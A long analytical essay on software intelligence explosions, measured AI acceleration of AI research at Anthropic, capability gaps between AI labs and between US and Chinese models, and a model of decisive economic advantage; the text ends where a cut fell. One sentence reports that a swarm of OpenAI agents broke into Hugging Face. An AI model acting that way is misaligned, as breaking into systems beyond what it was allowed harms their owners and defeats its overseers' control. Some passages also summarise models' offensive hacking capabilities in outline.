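Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. If a discovery doubles software efficiency, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then takes less time if it requires less than twice as much work. In a software intelligence explosion, doubling times keep getting shorter without matching growth in hardware.

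The condition depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If A is software efficiency and R is current research effort, the simplest model is

dA/dt = k·R·A^(1 − 1/r)

where k is a constant. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k·A^(2 − 1/r)

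This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B equal to 1 − 1/r. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before:

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings before the doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.4 |

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past improvements in algorithms that r may well exceed 1. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Software has to become 64 times as efficient before the doubling time halves if r is 1.2, but only four times as efficient if r is 2. With an r of 2, the acceleration is about as strong as the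 one Roodman found in the history of world output.

The loop also starts with a jump in speed, because replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce makes research faster even if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden combined the size of this jump with the returns to research, the distance to the physical limits of software and the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel. They thought there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips. A three-month lead equals nine months of progress at the old pace if three years are compressed into one, and two and a half years if ten are.

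Their model isolates software, whereas Davidson's influential "compute-centric" model of 2023 included spending on chips, improvements in hardware and the gradual automation of research. When Kokotajlo entered his own assumptions into Davidson's model, it projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and that growth would become explosive in mid-2028. Software and hardware speed up together in such a model, so the gap between the laboratory and the economy is smaller than in a pure software explosion.

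### What could slow the loop?

The simple model's returns to research account for discoveries becoming harder, but the model leaves out other things that slow progress. One is the limited computing power researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training. If AI makes a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive but the laboratory has no more chips for experiments, the effect on the pace of research depends on how well thought can replace testing. If the two are equally important and moderately interchangeable, research goes about three times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already busy, research goes no faster. An attempt to estimate how interchangeable they are from changes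 in the prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

The months it takes to train a new model also slow progress. Eth and Davidson considered this obstacle and the cost of experiments, and concluded that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. A developer can, for instance, use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes four times as efficient, the developer can halve the length of a training run and still put twice as much effective computing into the model. The shorter run gives up one of the two doublings that a run of the old length would have provided.

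Better algorithms may also be of no use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent work finding that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme example, a laboratory that stopped adding computing power would eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms were. Another possible explanation is that researchers found algorithms suited to large models simply because they expected to have more chips every year.

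AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%, and even if that step became free, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up briefly, then stop until AI could improve the other step too. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that frictions like these will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because the more AI agents a laboratory puts on a problem, the more of their work is duplicated or lost.

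All these constraints would also weaken a leader's advantage, but not equally. A shortage of ideas slows each developer on the same path when it reaches the same point, whereas a shortage of chips slows whoever has fewer of them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a follower with more computing power may move faster than a leader with better software.

### Is the loop already running?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more human researchers or chips. They multiplied the returns to research by how much research effort rises with AI capability and by how much capability rises with software efficiency. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

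They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. With their estimate of how capability responds to software, the condition then requires each extra point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points, which puts the product at a little under 0.6.

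This estimate is uncertain. The authors thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, but they also expected the gain per point to rise as models improved. Research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress did not speed up to match, the returns to research would be lower and the threshold higher. Two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

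Anthropic has a different threshold. Its safety policy defines a dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, with automation as the plausible cause, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model did not cross this threshold. The Substack writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7 times. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

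METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying confidential data and interviewing staff, appeared the same week. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

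These are the strongest signs so far that the loop is affecting the pace of progress, but outsiders can check only part of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence of acceleration also depends on including unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up with the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged trend.

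In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claims about automated research, partly because the claims relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

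The twofold acceleration came with much larger reported gains in productivity. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. By the time of METR's study, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra explains how a gain that large could only double the pace of progress. If software and computing power normally contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers and experiments then matter equally to software, tripling its pace takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra allows for a smaller effect, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because discoveries have become harder during the months of faster progress.

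Her calculation fits the employees' estimates surprisingly well, but both could be wrong in the same direction. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, and the model's result depends heavily on how much experiments matter. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that doubling times will keep getting shorter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. A laboratory can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible, or progress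 very quickly without reaching it. Anthropic's twofold acceleration could therefore be the beginning of an explosion or a large but limited gain from a new tool.

The employees' estimates illustrate the uncertainty. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they reported about half as large a gain. If the newer model is less than about five index points better, a doubling of productivity exceeds the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues require. If it is ten points better, the gain is only about 7% per point and the loop is still too weak.

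Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers this much sooner than most outside forecasters had projected, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Thezvi judges progress to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Both infer a trend from about a year of faster growth at one company, which is short compared with the time needed to train and test a few generations of models.

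### A large lead in software and a small one in factories

If everyone progresses twice as fast and the leader stays three months ahead, the capability ratio is squared. If software alone improves three times as fast, the ratio in software is cubed. The table compares leads in software, chips and output, with a developer's or country's stock growing at the same rate as the total:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Ratio for a 3-month lead | Ratio for a 6-month lead |
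|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, tripling each year | 7.6 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Software efficiency, improving three times as fast | 2.5 months | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| AI chips | 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Economic output | 23 years | 1.01 | 1.015 |

A developer six months ahead could thus have software five times as efficient as its rival's, while a country six months ahead in output would be only 1.5% richer. Chips are an exception to the slow growth of the physical economy. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a lead of a few months in chips can matter too.

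The table assumes that the follower speeds up as much as the leader, three or six months later. If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows. A company that progresses twice as fast as its rival for a year extends its lead by one year of the rival's progress. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results cannot show whether all the companies are accelerating or the gap between them is widening.

Anthropic regards the sources of its acceleration as valuable secrets. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave the same reason in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and added that a roadmap for going faster would make the risks worse. This is the hoarding that Kokotajlo expected early in a takeoff, though Anthropic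 still sells access to many of its models.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power if progress accelerates. But they think progress will probably accelerate first in a narrow set of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and the improvement of algorithms. The software loop can run on AI that is good at AI research but can't manage a shipyard, so a company could have a large lead in AI research without any lead in managing shipyards.

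The military value of a lead in AI depends mainly on how quickly better AI speeds up physical technology. In an earlier essay, Cotra suggested measuring takeoff by how much progress fields such as materials, batteries and robotics make in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. On what she calls the classic fast view, physical technology hardly changes during the software explosion, and then the resulting AI produces centuries of progress within months or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate mines, factories and chip production as well as research, and this takes years. She thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it gave the leader weapons technology centuries ahead. If it produced only better designs, the leader would still have to build the weapons.

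Economic growth could eventually become as fast as software progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. That is fast for an economy, but for most of that time a rival that started three months behind would have software at least as good as the leader had at the start, unless the leader had kept it from catching up.

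## How far apart are the leading developers now?

The leading AI developers are usually weeks to a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Both estimates come from tests of publicly available models, so they may not reflect a lead that a developer has with unreleased models.

### The top laboratories

The research group Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, and they had kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

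These figures measure how long each model led, and a company can stay in first place for longer by replacing its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, led for another 98, so the company was in first place for 194 days in a row. The 98 days Google DeepMind took to beat o1 are a better guide to OpenAI's clock-time lead. Epoch AI also counts any model that raises the top score as the new leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error. Several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

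The index also gives a rough idea of the distance between developers. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or slightly more than a point a month. The table uses this rate to turn differences in score into months, with scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

| Model | Developer | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | – |
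| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The order depends a lot on who released a model last. By these scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model when it came out in February, and OpenAI passed it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. The uncertainty ranges of all five models overlap, so the two or three months between the American companies may partly be noise. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November Anthropic led a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

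### Closed and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it, while a closed model stays with its developer. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these comparisons.

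That rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. If Epoch AI had required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or nearly seven months, depending on the measure.

The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to well-known public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. But the private results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse.

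In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from February on short, single-skill tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warned that the result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

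Later figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking, and in September open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Epoch AI and AISI use different methods, so it is unclear whether the gap widened over the summer. A model this far behind can still do real harm. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

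### The United States and China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the top of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, estimating that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind. CAISI tested models on nine benchmarks in five fields and scored them with a statistical method from school exams, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.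 If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, its model was only about two months behind.

Some reports describe near parity instead. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 puts the performance gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, a Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such percentages are compatible with a lag of many months. Kimi K2.6 scores only 5% less than GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but closing that gap would take almost seven months of progress. The percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

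The most recent news suggests a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November that Chinese developers might fall up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers now protect their models better against copying. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

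### Months and doublings of task length

A common way to express these gaps in doublings is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace a four-month lag is one doubling, so when the leader's model can handle eight-hour tasks, the follower's can handle four-hour ones.

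| Gap | Length | Doublings of task length | Leader's task length relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | 7 weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Open-weight models, May 2026 | 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 1.75 | 3.4 |

A model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as capable in general. It may be no better at hour-long tasks, and its longer horizon doesn't imply that it does twice as much research or earns twice as much money. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* observed that a longer horizon comes from succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks, while a higher score on the index requires progress on several benchmarks that other models find difficult. The doubling time for horizons also differs between fields and has fallen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models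 up to 2025, estimated it at about eight months for hacking tasks. At that rate, a four-month lag would be half a doubling.

### What public releases hide

How far behind a developer seems to be depends on the field. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

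The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. If so, a follower may find it easier to copy abilities that the leader's customers see every day than abilities the leader restricts to a few of them.

Benchmarks also stop separating models that get nearly everything right. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. But on a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

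Release dates can also hide a lead. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its index also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Some customers get a model long before others do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws before the model's public release. METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress had accelerated also depended on unreleased models.

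The true lead is the gap in months between the two companies' public models, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's delay. Suppose the follower's public models are four months behind. If the leader uses each model in-house for three months before releasing it and the follower waits one month, the true lead is six months. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and an AI company that began keeping its best models in-house for longer would look to them like one that had slowed down.

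### What closes a gap, and what widens it

Chinese developers are much closer to the Americans in capability than in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts their models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. That is a gap of four doublings, so if American computing power has doubled every seven months, as the world's total has, it was at China's present level more than two years ago.

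ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Copying, in a broad sense, has thus closed about half of the gap that would otherwise exist.

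Distillation is only part of this. A follower can also use its few chips on methods that the leader has already shown to work, or train on the same specialised data after it has become cheaper. Its researchers can read about promising techniques on American blogs or hear about them at parties in San Francisco, and spies can steal secrets or whole models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Nobody outside the companies can measure these channels separately, so ChinaTalk's estimate is much less certain than the gaps in test scores.

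Talent also affects how far apart developers are. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. Companies can also close gaps by hiring. After a disappointing model in 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory that summer and recruited researchers from its competitors. Its Muse Spark model came out the following April and scored 2.6 points below the best model at the time on Epoch AI's index, equivalent to a lag of a little over two months. Meta also has enormous computing power, so its recovery does not show that a good team would be enough by itself.

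The main forces that widen the gap are access to chips and the leader's use of its own best models. Export controls increase the leader's advantage in chips. The advantage from using its own models grows if they speed up research, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot access. But as Christiano argued, the need for income limits how much a leader can keep to itself.

### Spending a lead of weeks

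A leader can also use up its lead by slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slow down more than that, he argues, the others will pull ahead. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

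OpenAI has already made such a choice on a small scale. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, after a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At the usual rate of progress, two weeks is worth about half a point on Epoch AI's index, which is too little to measure reliably. But a model typically stays on top for only seven weeks, and two weeks is more than a quarter of that. A company can therefore pause this long without losing much of its lead over China, but it may lose first place to an American competitor. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause without an end date is harder to plan for, because no company knows how many weeks its lead will last.

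ChinaTalk doubts that slowing down would shrink the leader's advantage as much as Amodei's rule implies. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following American companies closely, and those companies hold back their models for six months longer, the followers will have only older models to learn from. The gap between publicly released models will shrink, but the real gap may stay the same or even grow. Restricting the research itself would reduce the lead, but ChinaTalk thinks it unlikely to eliminate it.

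### Are leads of 0.3 to 3 years common?

Kokotajlo's argument holds only if technology projects fairly often have leads of 0.3 to 3 years. He later asked for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, preferably not in niches that nobody else wanted to enter.

Some companies have held long leads. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and Blue Origin became the next company to do so almost ten years later. Intel began selling processors with three-dimensional transistors in 2012, about three years before Samsung and TSMC mass-produced theirs, but later lost its lead to TSMC. For more than a decade, the Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. These companies had to master very difficult manufacturing, which a competitor could not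 learn from the finished product. They are famous because their leads were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how common long leads are.

Agarwal and Gort found that new products went an average of 3.4 years before facing competition. This is a better guide, and it suggests that Kokotajlo's range was reasonable for technology in general. The range fits AI less well. Its lower end, 0.3 years, is about 110 days, and only GPT-4 has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for that long. But the average American lead over China, seven months, is well within the range.

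By Kokotajlo's standard of 30 industrial years, a seven-week lead would be decisive only if progress were more than 200 times as fast as in the industrial era, and a seven-month lead only if it were about 50 times as fast. The seven-month lead belongs to a group of competing American companies, so the American government could use it only if it gained control over at least one of them or persuaded them to cooperate.

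## When does a temporary lead become a lasting economic one?

A gap of a few months between AI developers could still decide the outcome if the economy then widened it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models when this could happen. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a form of competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage in productivity and income until no realistic action by the follower would restore the balance in time to matter.

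A decisive economic advantage differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking as well as on its size. A leader that is 20% richer may have one if the gap is growing and the follower can't stop it, while a leader that is ten times richer does not if the follower is catching up. Having one also doesn't imply that the leader can conquer or coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether wealth on this scale would turn into political or military power.

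### Two blocs and four gaps

The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a single country but not a company. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (how much a unit of work produces, whether a person or a machine does it), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does), hardware (the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI) and other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine the gap in income (output per person).

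Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. At a gap of 0 the blocs are equal, at 0.69 the leader has twice as much as the follower, and at 4.6 it has a hundred times as much. The technology gap changes according to

dx/dt = φ + λ·x + β·z

where x is the technology gap and z is the gap in the amount of AI that is actually running. In words, the technology gap grows by the leader's temporary head start (φ), plus the effect of the existing gap on itself (λ·x), plus what the leader learns from using more AI than the follower (β·z). A negative λ means that knowledge spreads and the follower catches up, much as it did through shared ideas in Kokotajlo's toy model. A positive λ means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology further, as in the software feedback loop.

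Suppose the head start is over and the leader learns nothing from deployment, so only λ matters. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves every five years. A leader whose technology is 28% better than the follower's (a gap of 0.25) will be 13% ahead after five years and 6% ahead after ten. If λ is 0.5, the gap doubles about every 17 months, and each doubling squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. The same leader's technology will be 21 times as good as the follower's after five years and more than ten million billion times as good after ten. The ten-year figure is absurd because the model has no physical limits. Sytsma notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up intensified as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

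The other gaps work in a similar way. Better technology leads to more deployment, at a rate ρ, but a leader has to slow down if it wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. A richer bloc builds hardware faster, at a rate μ. Sytsma ran the model with two assumptions about other capital. If this capital adjusts quickly, investment follows productivity at once, and the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If it adjusts slowly, only 70% of that sum shows up in income at first, and the rest arrives over years as the leader builds more factories and equipment.

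### How a lead can grow

The lead grows whenever λ is positive, a case Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. It can also grow when λ is negative and technology is spreading to the follower.

One way is through deployment. AI in use generates data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads to more use. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

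β·ρ > λ·λ_z

where λ_z is the rate at which the deployment gap would close by itself. If both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending part of its extra income on chips and data centres. These let it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more, while the poorer follower cannot afford to keep up. The lead then grows when

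β·μ > λ·(λ_h + μ)

where λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. If λ and λ_h are both −0.2 and β is 1, the highest value Sytsma allows, μ has to be above 0.033. In Sytsma's calibration this corresponds to investing a little over 3% of output a year. The lowest value Sytsma considers is 0.3%, which reflects recent spending on cloud infrastructure of about $410 billion a year worldwide, and the highest is 10%, comparable to a wartime mobilisation. At the lowest value, this route would be closed unless technology spread to the follower very slowly.

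### The simulated runs

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and capital adjustment (fast or slow). Each run covers 20 years. As a marker of severity, Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years. If it then invested a tenth of its income in hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment.

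| Head start | Capital adjustment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
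| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead fades. A longer head start does make a growing lead larger after 20 years, but a head start eight times as long raises the share of cases with a 100-fold gap by only 16 to 20 percentage points. Slow capital adjustment mostly delays the outcome.

Sytsma describes every run with a growing lead as showing a decisive economic advantage, but many of these leads were modest. In the runs that stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. Few governments would think a rival 30% richer had left them permanently behind.

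Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ). Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel alone drove two. Flywheels were rare because the leader usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, and reinvestment in hardware took over as the main source of growth. The condition for a flywheel is often met. With Sytsma's ranges, the right-hand side of the inequality is never above 0.11, and the product of β and ρ, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.11 about two-thirds of the time.

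The extreme gaps also took a long time to develop. According to the summary version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run took about ten years to reach a 100-fold gap with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

### Can the follower stop a growing lead?

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader had become five times as rich. In one response, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains in order to slow both its research and its deployment. In the other, "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, certification and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which the response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20:

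| Response at a fivefold income gap | Self-reinforcing technology | Other mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

Denial does poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because Sytsma models its effect as small. Even strong denial lowers λ by only 0.06, while λ can be as high as 0.5, so in most of these runs the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would work better. It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions, unless it controlled something the leader could not replace.

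Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked in about a quarter of runs if the follower began early, but half as often if it began at a fivefold gap. When other mechanisms drove the lead, strong denial worked almost equally well across the early starting points. At a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 30% for weak denial. These two percentages are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

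### What counts as a six-month head start?

In the model, a "six-month" head start is a six-month period in which outside advantages, such as better research facilities or more favourable regulation, widen the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. It does not mean that the leader is six months ahead. For each gap, the simulation draws a rate of widening between 0 and 1 per year. The advantages fade once the period ends.

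At the middle of the range, six months of extra growth produce a gap of 0.25 in technology and another of 0.25 in deployment. If capital adjusts quickly, the two gaps make the leader 65% richer than the follower, before counting any feedback. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 17 years to grow that much. A clock-time lead of six months would make the leader 65% richer only if output doubled about every eight months.

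At the top of the range, 24 months of extra growth alone would make the leader about 55 times as rich as the follower, most of the way to the 100-fold mark. So the row for a three-month head start doesn't mean that an AI developer three months ahead, or its country, has a 46% chance of becoming overwhelmingly rich.

### Why the shares of runs are not probabilities

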